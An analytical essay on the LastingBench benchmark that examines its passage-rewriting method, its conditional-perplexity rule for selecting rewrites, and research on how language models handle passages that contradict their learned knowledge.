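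Human annotators did similar work for an earlier benchmark, *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which has English and Chinese questions with contexts of roughly 16,000 to 256,000 words. Six of its eleven datasets use keyword and phrase replacement. For each question, an annotator chose words or phrases to replace and wrote a substitute for each. These replaced the original wording in the question, the answer and the entire context. The annotator then reviewed the result and revised the substitutes until nothing conflicted.

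In the Exeter item, this would replace "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter" with "Edmund Cecil of Stamford" everywhere, including in the 5th Earl's own article. The sentence about his eldest son would then be about Edmund's son, so the passages would agree on who the 6th Earl's father was. The number of steps would stay the same because the sentences keep their structure. The method would miss variants such as "the fifth Earl" or "Lord Exeter", and Edmund would still pass on an earldom he doesn't seem to have held.

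The guidelines for annotators address some of these problems. Yuan and colleagues told annotators to prefer words without synonyms, since it is hard to catch every synonym in a long text. The new statements could contradict common knowledge as long as the context supported the answer and was consistent about everything related to it. Annotators were also told to change as many words as possible, whereas the LastingBench prompt specifies as few changes as possible. Words in the question can be replaced too, so a model may no longer recognise the question's subject. The method therefore partly involves inventing new facts as well as contradicting real ones.

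After a trial round, five master's students, three involved in language-model research and two studying linguistics, made 1,924 replacements. Two people completed the English part, with 711 replacements for 226 questions, in two days, or about 56 questions per person per day. At that rate, one person could review LastingBench's 540 or so rewrites in about ten working days, so the time needed is not much of a reason to skip the check.

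However, the two annotators can't have read every context in full. Even the shortest contexts have about 16,000 words, so reading one for each English question at 250 words a minute would take around 240 hours, and the annotators had 32. They must have searched the texts or concentrated on the relevant passages. Yuan and colleagues give no error rate for the finished items, so the human check is also hard to assess.

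The table shows how the replacements affected the scores of three models on 124 questions drawn from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Scores are out of 100 on a stricter version of F1, which gives no credit unless the model's answer contains enough of the important words in the correct answer.

| Model | Closed-book, before | Closed-book, after | With 16,000-word context, before | With 16,000-word context, after |
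|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.1 | 6.1 | 30.7 | 23.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.2 | 5.0 | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.5 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

The replacements cut closed-book scores by about 60% for the two models whose closed-book scores had been highest. Some of the remaining score probably comes from guessing on yes/no and comparison questions. When given the context, both models lost about seven points. ChatGLM3 lost almost the same number of points closed-book, as expected if the lost points had come from remembered answers. With only 124 questions, though, such a close match is partly luck.

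The results on MultiFieldQA complicate that explanation. Yuan and colleagues had already removed the questions that a model could answer from common sense, which left 101 in the English set. After the replacements, ChatGLM3 still lost 7.9 points on the English set with the shortest contexts (41.5 to 33.5), while its score on the Chinese set barely changed (44.8 to 44.9). Either the model could still answer many of the English questions from memory, or the altered English text was harder to process.

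The clearest evidence that the replacement works comes from a test that hides a single fact at 200 different positions in a long text. LongChat-7B can process only about 32,000 tokens, so it saw at most an eighth of a 256,000-word text. It still scored 85.8 before the replacement, which it could only have done by answering from memory, and 7.0 afterward. ChatGLM3, with the same limit, scored 13.0 both before and after, about what a model would get if it answered only when it could see the fact.

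LongChat also lost points when the fact was always within its limit. On the 16,000-word texts, its score fell from 65.5 to 42.3, while ChatGLM3 stayed at 100. Some of LongChat's original score there may also have come from memory. But Yuan and colleagues report that models sometimes identify an altered fact as false and answer with the real one, despite instructions to answer only from the context. They count this as a failure to follow instructions.

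## Choosing among rewrites by conditional perplexity

LastingBench generates several rewrites of each supporting passage and keeps one, which Fang and colleagues choose using a score based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a piece of text. They want the rewrite that most strongly contradicts what the model knows, but the formula they print selects the rewrite that makes the question easiest to predict.

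### Perplexity

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure how predictable an existing text is, we can run it through the model and record the probability of each token that actually occurs. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the usual definition, which for a text of n tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

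Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 50 means it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

Conditional perplexity is the perplexity of a text when the model has read some other text first. Here is an example with invented probabilities, treating each word of "Who built Burghley House" as one token:

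| Word | Probability, question alone | Probability after a passage about the house |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| built | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Burghley | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| House | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four (product) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Perplexity | 31.6 | 10 |

The passage makes the question 100 times more probable, mostly because it has just mentioned "Burghley", which makes that name 25 times more probable.

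The average includes only the question's tokens. Hugging Face's example code excludes tokens used only as context by labeling them −100.

### What the formula selects

For a question q and the i-th rewrite Cᵢ, Fang and colleagues define the conditional perplexity score as

CPPL(Cᵢ, q) = PPL(q) − PPL(q | Cᵢ)

and keep the rewrite with the highest score. In the Burghley example, the score is 31.6 − 10 = 21.6.

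PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question alone, so it is the same for every rewrite and can't affect their order. The highest CPPL therefore always belongs to the rewrite with the lowest PPL(q | Cᵢ). And since the question has the same number of tokens each time, that is the rewrite after which the question is most probable:

highest CPPL = lowest PPL(q | Cᵢ) = highest p(q | Cᵢ)

The formula includes neither the original answer nor the replacement answer. Fang and colleagues write that a higher score indicates "a stronger contradiction to the model's internal knowledge", but this doesn't follow from the formula. A passage can make a question more predictable whether it contradicts, confirms or doesn't address the model's belief about the answer.

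If the unaltered passage were among the candidates, it would probably get a higher score than the rewrite, even though it contradicts nothing. The question asks for the paternal grandfather of "John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter". The unaltered passage correctly calls the 6th Earl the son of "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", which repeats more of the question's words than the rewrite's "Edmund Cecil of Stamford".

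The same tendency could affect which replacement answer enters the benchmark. Suppose one rewrite makes the 6th Earl the son of Edmund Cecil, and another makes him the son of "John Cecil, 4th Earl of Exeter". Other things being equal, the rule would favour the 4th Earl, because his name and title overlap with the question. But they also overlap with the original answer, "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". A model that ignored the passage and gave that answer from memory would fail on exact match but still score 0.83 on token F1, so F1 would hardly penalise it.

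CPPL may have a weaker, indirect connection to contradiction. Perhaps a startling claim about someone's father makes a question about the family more likely to come next. This would be easy to check by scoring the rewrites for both CPPL and contradiction and comparing the two rankings, but Fang and colleagues don't report doing so.

### The link to mutual information

Taking logarithms shows more clearly what kind of quantity this is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable one text becomes in the presence of another:

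PMI(q; C) = log [ p(q | C) / p(q) ]

It is zero if the passage makes no difference to the question's probability. If we replace the two perplexities in CPPL with their logarithms, we get

log PPL(q) − log PPL(q | C) = PMI(q; C) / n

which is the pointwise mutual information per token of the question. In the Burghley example, the left side is log 31.6 − log 10 = 1.15, and four tokens at 1.15 each make 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

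For a single question, CPPL, its log version and the PMI all rank the rewrites in the same order, but across questions they can differ a lot. A passage that lowers one question's perplexity from 200 to 100 has a CPPL of 100, while a passage that lowers another question's from 10 to 5 has a CPPL of 5. Both halve the perplexity, so the log version gives both 0.69. Logarithms are therefore better for setting a minimum score for the whole benchmark.

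PMI is also symmetric, so the chosen passage is the one whose own probability would rise most if the question came first. This is a sensible measure of how relevant a passage is to a question. Search engines have long ranked documents by the probability of the query given the document, a method called query likelihood, and the LastingBench rule ranks rewrites the same way.

### An example where the rule picks the weaker contradiction

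Consider two rewrites for the Exeter item, both of which leave the sentence about the 7th Earl's parents unchanged:

- Plain rewrite: "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was the son of Edmund Cecil of Stamford and Anne Cavendish."
- Echoing rewrite: "Some accounts name Edmund Cecil of Stamford as the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter."

The numbers in this table are invented, but they go in the direction one would expect:

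| | No passage | Plain rewrite | Echoing rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| CPPL | | 12 | 16 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the replacement answer | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Probability of any other answer | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The echoing rewrite contains nearly the whole question, which makes the question very predictable, so the rule selects that rewrite. But the phrase "some accounts" weakens its claim, and the model still assigns the original answer a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.05 after the plain rewrite.

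The echoing rewrite is also a worse test item because it reduces the question's two steps to one. Other multi-hop questions probably have the same problem. A question about two linked facts uses words from both ends of the chain, so a sentence that joins both ends tends to make the question more predictable than two sentences that each contain half. The rule therefore favours the shortcuts that Trivedi and colleagues worked to keep out of MuSiQue.

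How often this happens depends on the rewrites available. The prompt calls for only necessary changes, so most candidates may differ from the plain rewrite only in the grandfather's name. In that case, applying the rule would mostly mean choosing between names.

### Other ways to read the rule

The score could still help filter out irrelevant rewrites. A rewriting model sometimes strays from the question, for example by changing the 6th Earl's mother and leaving the father vague. That would probably make the question a little less predictable, so the rule would tend to discard that version. A minimum score would be enough for this purpose, whereas taking the highest score also favors passages that echo the question. CPPL is an indirect filter for fluency, and the perplexity of the passage itself would be a more natural measure.

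Another possibility is that the sign is reversed. "Conditional perplexity" normally means PPL(q | C), without any subtraction, and Fang and colleagues write that they select the rewrite with the highest conditional perplexity. That would be the passage after which the question is hardest to predict. This seems closer to a search for conflict, and it would select the plain rewrite in the example above, but only because that rewrite repeats fewer of the question's words. An irrelevant paragraph, such as one about the wool trade in Stamford, would score higher than either rewrite. The subtraction also appears in both the main text and the algorithm, each time with the instruction to take the maximum, so a misprint would have had to occur twice.

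The released code may also compute something other than the printed formula. If it calculated the perplexity of the original answer after each passage, a higher value would mean a stronger contradiction. But if it mistakenly included the passage's tokens in the average, a 60-token passage would outweigh a 16-token question, and the rule would mostly select the passage that the model found least surprising. Fang and colleagues' README directs users to main_gpu.py for the complete process of finding and rewriting evidence, but it doesn't mention perplexity, and its example command has no setting for the number of rewrites or the model that scores them. The documentation therefore neither contradicts the paper's formula nor confirms that the code computes it.

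### Measures that include the answers

A score for contradiction has to involve the answers. The simplest is the fall in the probability of the original answer a* once the model has read the passage:

log p(a* | q) − log p(a* | q, Cᵢ)

In the example, this log ratio is log(0.60/0.05) = 2.5 for the plain rewrite and log(0.60/0.35) = 0.5 for the echoing one, so it correctly ranks the plain rewrite higher. It also shows when the model has no remembered answer to contradict. If the model gives the original answer a probability close to zero without the passage, no rewrite can lower that probability much.

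This measure can also go wrong, because a passage can undermine the original answer without supporting another one. "Nobody knows who the 6th Earl's father was" might lower the probability of the 5th Earl a great deal and leave the question unanswerable. It would be safer to look at the replacement answer a′ as well, for example by using the log odds between the two:

log [ p(a′ | q, Cᵢ) / p(a* | q, Cᵢ) ]

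This comes to 2.9 for the plain rewrite and 0.5 for the echoing one.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that covers every possible answer, in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. Their persuasion score is the distance between the model's answer probabilities with a passage and without it. If we take the answers without a passage as the baseline, the formula is

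persuasion(C, q) = Σ p(a | q, C) × log [ p(a | q, C) / p(a | q) ]

with the sum running over all answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Treating "any other answer" as a single answer, the plain rewrite scores 3.8 and the echoing rewrite 1.9. Du and colleagues also define a susceptibility score, which is the average persuasion over many different passages. A low value means that the model's answer barely moves, whatever it reads. Susceptibility can't be used to choose between two rewrites of one passage because it belongs to the question and not to the passage, but it could identify questions on which a model is likely to stick to its original answer after any rewrite.

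However, the persuasion score doesn't show the direction of the change, so it needs to be combined with a check on which answer became more likely. If the true passage raised the model's probability for the 5th Earl from 0.60 to 0.99, the score would be about 0.5, even though the passage supported the answer that was already most likely.

"Strong contradiction" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a passage conflicts sharply with what the model believes, or that it changes the model's answer. Replacing "Dubai" with "Mars" creates a sharp conflict, but a model might reject the new answer. The prior improbability of the replacement answer, −log p(a′ | q), measures the conflict. The other measures in this section capture how much the passage shifted the model's answer.

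The choice of rewrite affects the difficulty of the benchmark. Scores will be higher if we keep the rewrites that change the answer most, because this selects items on which models follow the text readily, and lower if we keep those that change it least, partly because some of those passages are unclear. The most defensible rule is probably to use the measure as a threshold for whether a model can get the replacement answer from the passage, and then to choose at random among the rewrites that pass.

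### Whose probabilities

All of these scores depend on a particular model's probabilities. Fang and colleagues don't name the model that computes perplexity or give the number of rewrites per item, though the rule has no effect unless there are at least two. DeepSeek-R1, their leakage detector, is the natural candidate for the model. Its weights are public, but it has 671 billion parameters, probably too many for the four graphics cards in the README's example settings, so they may have used a smaller model.

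The choice of scoring model may not matter much for CPPL. A model that had learned nothing about the Cecils could still assign a high probability to a question about the 7th Earl after a passage about him, which is another sign that the score has little to do with knowledge. The choice is crucial for the measures based on answers. A small model that has learned nothing about the 5th Earl has no remembered answer for the passage to contradict, so its scores would be no guide to GPT-4o, which may have learned a lot about him.

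GPT-4o's own scores would be hard to get because perplexity requires the probabilities of input tokens, which developers of closed models generally don't provide. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for UK AISI's testing software Inspect, describes one scorer for whole texts and another for a target that follows some context, which is the kind CPPL needs. Both require input probabilities, which Inspect can currently get only from vLLM, a program for running open models, either directly or through Amazon's SageMaker service.

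The answer-based measures can still be estimated for a closed model by asking it the same question 50 times, with and without the passage, and counting how often it gives each answer. In the example, we would expect the original answer about 3 times in 50 after the plain rewrite and 17 or 18 times after the echoing one, a difference large enough to separate them easily. The estimate is less precise for rare answers. If the original answer never appears in 50 attempts, its true probability could still be as high as about 6%.

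Hugging Face points out that a model's perplexity depends directly on how it divides text into tokens. One model may split "Burghley" into three tokens and another into two, so averaging their CPPL scores would mix different units. Ranking the rewrites separately for each model and then combining the ranks would avoid this.

### Length and averaging

Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. In the example from Hugging Face, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 19.44 on a collection of Wikipedia articles split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. Splitting the same articles into overlapping blocks gave about half of the tokens more preceding text and lowered the model's perplexity to 16.44.

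*Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on five open models. Lengthening the text from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, without splitting it, reduced perplexity by about a fifth for every model (from 10.1 to 8.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, for example). The effect was much larger for short stretches, where widening the block available to the model from 16 tokens to 1,024 reduced perplexity by 57% to 62%.

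Those experiments scored running text, whereas CPPL scores a fixed question after passages of slightly different lengths, so the percentages don't apply to it. But three retrieved sentences contain perhaps 60 to 100 tokens, and at that length a little more text can make a noticeable difference. A rewrite that adds an explanatory clause has more chances to mention a name or relationship from the question. The prompt's request for minimal changes should keep most rewrites close in length, but the selection rule will tend to favour the longer ones.

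The obvious correction is to compare only rewrites of similar length. Dividing the score by passage length would be a poor alternative because it would favor rewrites that omit information the reader needs.

Perplexity also gives every token equal weight. *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* argues that this makes it an unreliable measure of how well models handle long inputs, because the average hides the few tokens that depend on understanding the text. The question about the 7th Earl similarly mixes a few names and relationships that depend on the passage with words such as "is" and "of" that hardly do.

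Averaging could also weaken the better measures. In "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", nearly everything after the number is easy to predict once the model has begun naming an earl. If the rewrite makes the grandfather the 4th Earl, the two answers differ by a single token, and an average over the whole phrase will understate how much the model's prediction has changed. Summing the log probabilities instead avoids this, but penalises the longer answer when the lengths differ. Counting sampled answers avoids both problems.

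CPPL also conditions only on the rewritten sentences. The tested models receive those sentences among thousands of words of other text, some of which may contradict them, so a rewrite that contradicts the rest of the context can score as well as one that is consistent with it.

### The one comparison with a simpler method

Fang and colleagues tested the rewriting stage in one experiment, using HotpotQA and ten of their eleven models. They replaced the usual rewriting by prompting a model to make up a random alternative answer and change the supporting sentences to match. The table gives each model's exact-match score on the original questions and how many percentage points it lost with each kind of rewriting.

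| Model | Original score | Points lost, random replacement answer | Points lost, full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.65 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.46 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.60 | 17 | 27 | 10 |
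| Phi-4 | 0.50 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 21 | 29 | 8 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 4.9 |

The random replacements lower the mean from 0.60 to 0.45 and the full method lowers it to 0.41, so about three-quarters of the fall comes without the special rewriting. (Phi-4's original score is 0.57 elsewhere in the paper, but using that figure changes the share by only about a percentage point.)

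The remaining five points are less certain than a result from ten models might suggest. All ten answered the same questions, so if one set of rewrites happened to contain more confusing passages, every model would be affected. The difference also varies widely, from 13 points for Llama-3.1-70B to at most one point for two of the Qwen models and six points in the other direction for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this variation may be random, because the README's example evaluation commands use a temperature of 0.5, which means a model can answer the same item differently on different runs.

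Fang and colleagues conclude that their rewriting resists cheating better than random rewriting does. That may be true, but a prompt that asks for a "plausible but intentionally misleading" answer could also produce harder or more confusing passages, and a random answer may stand out more.

The experiment provides no specific evidence that the perplexity step helps. Fang and colleagues write that they replaced the rewriting component and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. If the rest includes choosing by CPPL, both versions used it, and the five-point difference comes from the prompts. If they counted CPPL as part of the rewriting component and removed it too, the experiment cannot distinguish its effect from that of the prompts. The README lists a separate script for random rewriting, which fits either reading.

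A direct test of the perplexity step would use the same prompt and the same set of rewrites to build three versions of the benchmark, one with the highest-scoring rewrite for each item, one with the lowest, and one with a rewrite chosen at random. If the highest-scoring version were no better than the random one at lowering the probability of the original answer, LastingBench could drop the perplexity step. The rewrites already exist, so the main work would be running the models on the extra versions. But small differences in accuracy would be hard to detect. If a model's result changed on a fifth of the items between two versions, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 600 items, slightly more than the 540 or so that LastingBench rewrote across all four datasets. The probability of the original answer would probably show a difference with fewer items, because it can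 change even when the model's final answer stays the same.

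## What models do when a passage contradicts what they know

A rewritten item works only if a model that reads the new passage gives the new answer. If the model already knows the real answer, the passage contradicts its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. This disagreement is called a knowledge conflict. Context faithfulness means answering according to the passage, whether or not the passage is true.

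Faithfulness is different from truthfulness, which means giving the answer that is true of the world. The two lead to the same answer on an unaltered benchmark but not on a rewritten one. Faithfulness is also different from reasoning. In the rewritten Exeter item, a model might work out that the passages make Edmund Cecil of Stamford the 7th Earl's grandfather but still answer from memory with the real one, "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", which is unfaithful despite the good reasoning. Another model might pick Edmund because his name stands out among all the earls, which is faithful but takes hardly any reasoning.

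When a passage is counterfactual, a model can't rely on recall, and it also has to give an answer it knows to be false. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that this is an unusual demand, because developers mostly train models to be accurate about the world. *CRiT-QA* (2026), a benchmark of multi-hop questions with counterfactual passages, omits this demand when it repeats the common view that such passages require "genuine reasoning rather than mere factual recall".

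### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with another name, date or number of the same type. In their example, they change "Germany" to "Taiwan" in "The United States declared war on Germany", and a model asked whom the US fought in the First World War still answers "Germany". They mainly tested T5, a Google model, after training it on similar questions. They counted only the questions that it answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

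Their measure is the memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer after the swap, and p_s is the share on which it gives the replacement answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving the original answer to 20, the replacement answer to 50 and something else to 30. The ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. It excludes the 30 other answers, but these would count as errors on a benchmark, so the model would score 50% and 30 of its 50 errors would not be remembered answers.

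In the experiments, the model often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the replacement. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these answers and found that the model had made up almost half, while some were variants of the right answer ("Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam"). Some of the altered passages were also unclear. Human readers picked out the replacement answer in 82% of altered passages, compared with 91% for the original answer in unaltered ones.

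A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean a model is faithful. As Du and colleagues note, the model may never have known the original answer, so it couldn't have given it from memory. T5's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that set.

The ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions from an unfamiliar news dataset rose from 21.4% to 25.8%, so learning to rely on the passage also helped with ordinary reading. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on a counterfactual benchmark by training it to rely on passages, without making it any better at combining facts.

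*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less memorisation, below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another, in a model trained with several passages per question. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 with a single retrieved passage, which often didn't contain the answer. They found that T5 ignored passages more often when the ones retrieved for training were worse, so their high memorisation ratios partly result from how the model was trained.

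### Making the false version more convincing

Swapping names in a passage can make it odd. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers suspected that clumsy passages like this had made earlier models appear to answer stubbornly from memory, so they had ChatGPT write new ones from scratch. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and museums.

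Models readily accepted the contradicting passages. With two such passages and no other evidence, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. However, some of the passages gave the true answer, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. Before filtering, GPT-4 had answered nearly half of the questions wrongly, so models were sometimes accepting a correction.

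When one passage supported the remembered answer and another contradicted it, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65%, and to about 80% for the most popular subjects. This is a serious problem for LastingBench because its search can miss a sentence that still supports the original answer, and one such sentence may be enough to make a model give the answer it remembers.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison of bare and elaborated falsehoods. It covers 31 open-weight models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The bare version is a single sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. The elaborated version is a coherent, fluent passage of about 120 tokens that expands on the same claim. The 2,146 questions are about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies'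 founders and headquarters.

Every model gave the passage's false answer more often when the passage was coherent. The share of questions on which that answer appeared in the first ten tokens of output rose by a median of 0.19, with a range of 0.01 to 0.57 across models. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | In-context answers, bare statement | In-context answers, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
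| GPT-2 medium | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 0.39 | 0.97 |

The models that most often resisted the bare statement tended to gain the most, while the GPT-2 models had little room to improve. Coherence may not be the only reason, since the passage is also longer and gives the model more text supporting the claim. In a separate test on capitals, stating the bare falsehood twice brought all seven Pythia models to between 85% and 97%. Extra length alone had mixed effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered the smallest Ministral-3 base model by 39 points.

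Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memorisation across all the models. This is partly because small models know less. The Pythia models up to 2.8B couldn't name any book's author even without a conflict. Models were also more likely to answer with a country's real capital if the country was frequently mentioned, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised memorisation by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

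The wording of the prompt mattered more than any of this. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Context faithfulness therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a benchmark that uses one prompt measures faithfulness only under that prompt.

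Another test by Fouilhé and colleagues shows that a model can give the in-context answer without understanding the text. When they changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred the named city to the real capital 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". It was apparently copying the city it had seen. Pythia-12B's rate fell from 51% without the "not" to 9% with it, so the larger model did take the word into account. The smallest model would have scored highest on a rewritten benchmark.

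These results may not apply to current assistants. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without the usual chat formatting and limited its output to ten tokens, which is too short for a reasoning model to reason before answering. They also tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

### How false, and how well known

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how far a document's false answer was from the truth. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to varying degrees. For example, "Bob Green" could become the plausible "Rob Greene", the fictitious "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the comical "Blob Lawnface".

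Models accepted a document's answer less often the further it was from the answer they would have given without the document. They also accepted it 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject, when the probability they gave their own answer was ten percentage points higher.

Models also differed a lot in how readily they gave way. On questions that they could answer correctly without a document, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. But when the documents were accurate, both models answered 94% of all questions correctly. A benchmark made of ClashEval's altered documents would rank GPT-4o far above Claude Opus at reading, although they did equally well with accurate documents. (The standard prompt only told them to use the retrieved text to answer, so Claude Opus wasn't disobeying when it rejected an error.)

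Models were less likely to adopt the false answer when given more text. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o's rate of adopting it fell from 58% to 38%. Some of those documents may have supported the true answer, which would also lower the rate. The contexts in LongBench are much longer than the ones in this test.

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested models on passages that contradict common knowledge. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write passages supporting false answers, such as that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People gave the supported answer for 95% of a sample, so the passages were clear enough. Larger models were not reliably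 more faithful to the passages.

GPT-4o seems to have understood the science passages but not followed them. It answered 85% of Ming and colleagues' questions correctly when given ordinary passages from ten other datasets, so poor reading is unlikely to explain its result.

Newer models still behave this way. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro only on questions all five could already answer. The models adopted the false answer least often on FaithEval's passages. They adopted it in most cases on the other datasets, which included Xie and colleagues' questions and new ones on psychology, economics and health. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the correct answer most often.

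Luo and colleagues also found that only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and that models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the real answer. The psychology passages misled the models most and drew the fewest objections. When the researchers put false documents into realistic tasks, the share of responses that pointed out a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter as the documents became more plausible.

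### Telling the model to use only the passage

A prompt can direct a model to favor either the passage or its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt to adhere to the context and not rely on previous knowledge, and a loose one that allowed "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 accepted the documents less often, and its own confidence had more effect on whether it accepted them.

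The clearest result is in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Jeripity Venkata asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, 200 questions, half about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the real one.

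Another prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. One question was about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer whom the false document called a politician. When Jeripity Venkata presented the claim only as coming from a source, Claude accepted it and suggested there might be another man of that name. Claude rejected the claim under the own-knowledge prompt. It gave the same three facts about Seki's life both times, so neither its knowledge nor its reading of the document explains the change.

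GPT-4o complied at least 95% of the time in this experiment but less than half the time in FaithEval, where Ming and colleagues had also told it to use "only the information provided in the context". The most likely reason is the subject matter, because a false claim about who directed a film is much easier to accept than a claim that wood is magnetic. FaithEval also listed the real answer among the options, which may have made the model more likely to choose it. Most LastingBench items concern names, dates and places, so a strict instruction should work fairly well on them if the rewrite is plausible and no sentence supporting the original answer remains.

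### What this means for choosing a rewrite

Fang and colleagues aim for the rewrite that contradicts the model's knowledge most strongly. But models tend to reject stronger contradictions, so the item depends more on whether the model accepts the passage and less on reading comprehension.

A model has the strongest grounds for rejecting a rewritten passage when it can answer the question from memory. Those questions also most need rewritten passages, so the problem can't be avoided, but it is a reason to keep the factual changes small.

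The replacement answer has to share few words with the original, or token F1 will hardly penalise a remembered answer. If the original answer is a nobleman, another nobleman of the right generation with a different surname would be believable and distinct.

### Does giving the real fact show a failure to read?

The case for counting a remembered answer as a reading failure runs as follows:

1. The rewritten passage supports the replacement answer and not the original one.
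2. A model that reads the passage properly will work out which answer it supports.
3. A model that has worked this out will give that answer.
4. This model gave the original answer.
5. Therefore it did not read the passage properly.

The first premise fails when the rewrite is defective, and the second is close to a definition of reading. The third is the weakest, because a model may understand the passage and judge it to be wrong. In one example of how this can look to an observer, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation in adults.

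| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when it was 300. It would have answered 20 mg every time if it had ignored the document, so it apparently read "300 mg" and rejected it. This is a single example, but it fits the finding that acceptance falls as the error grows. The responses Luo and colleagues collected are more direct evidence, since a model can't point out that a passage conflicts with what it knows unless it has understood the passage.

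A defender of rewriting can reply that if the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, even where the passage is wrong, then answering with the real fact is incorrect, whether or not the model detects the error.

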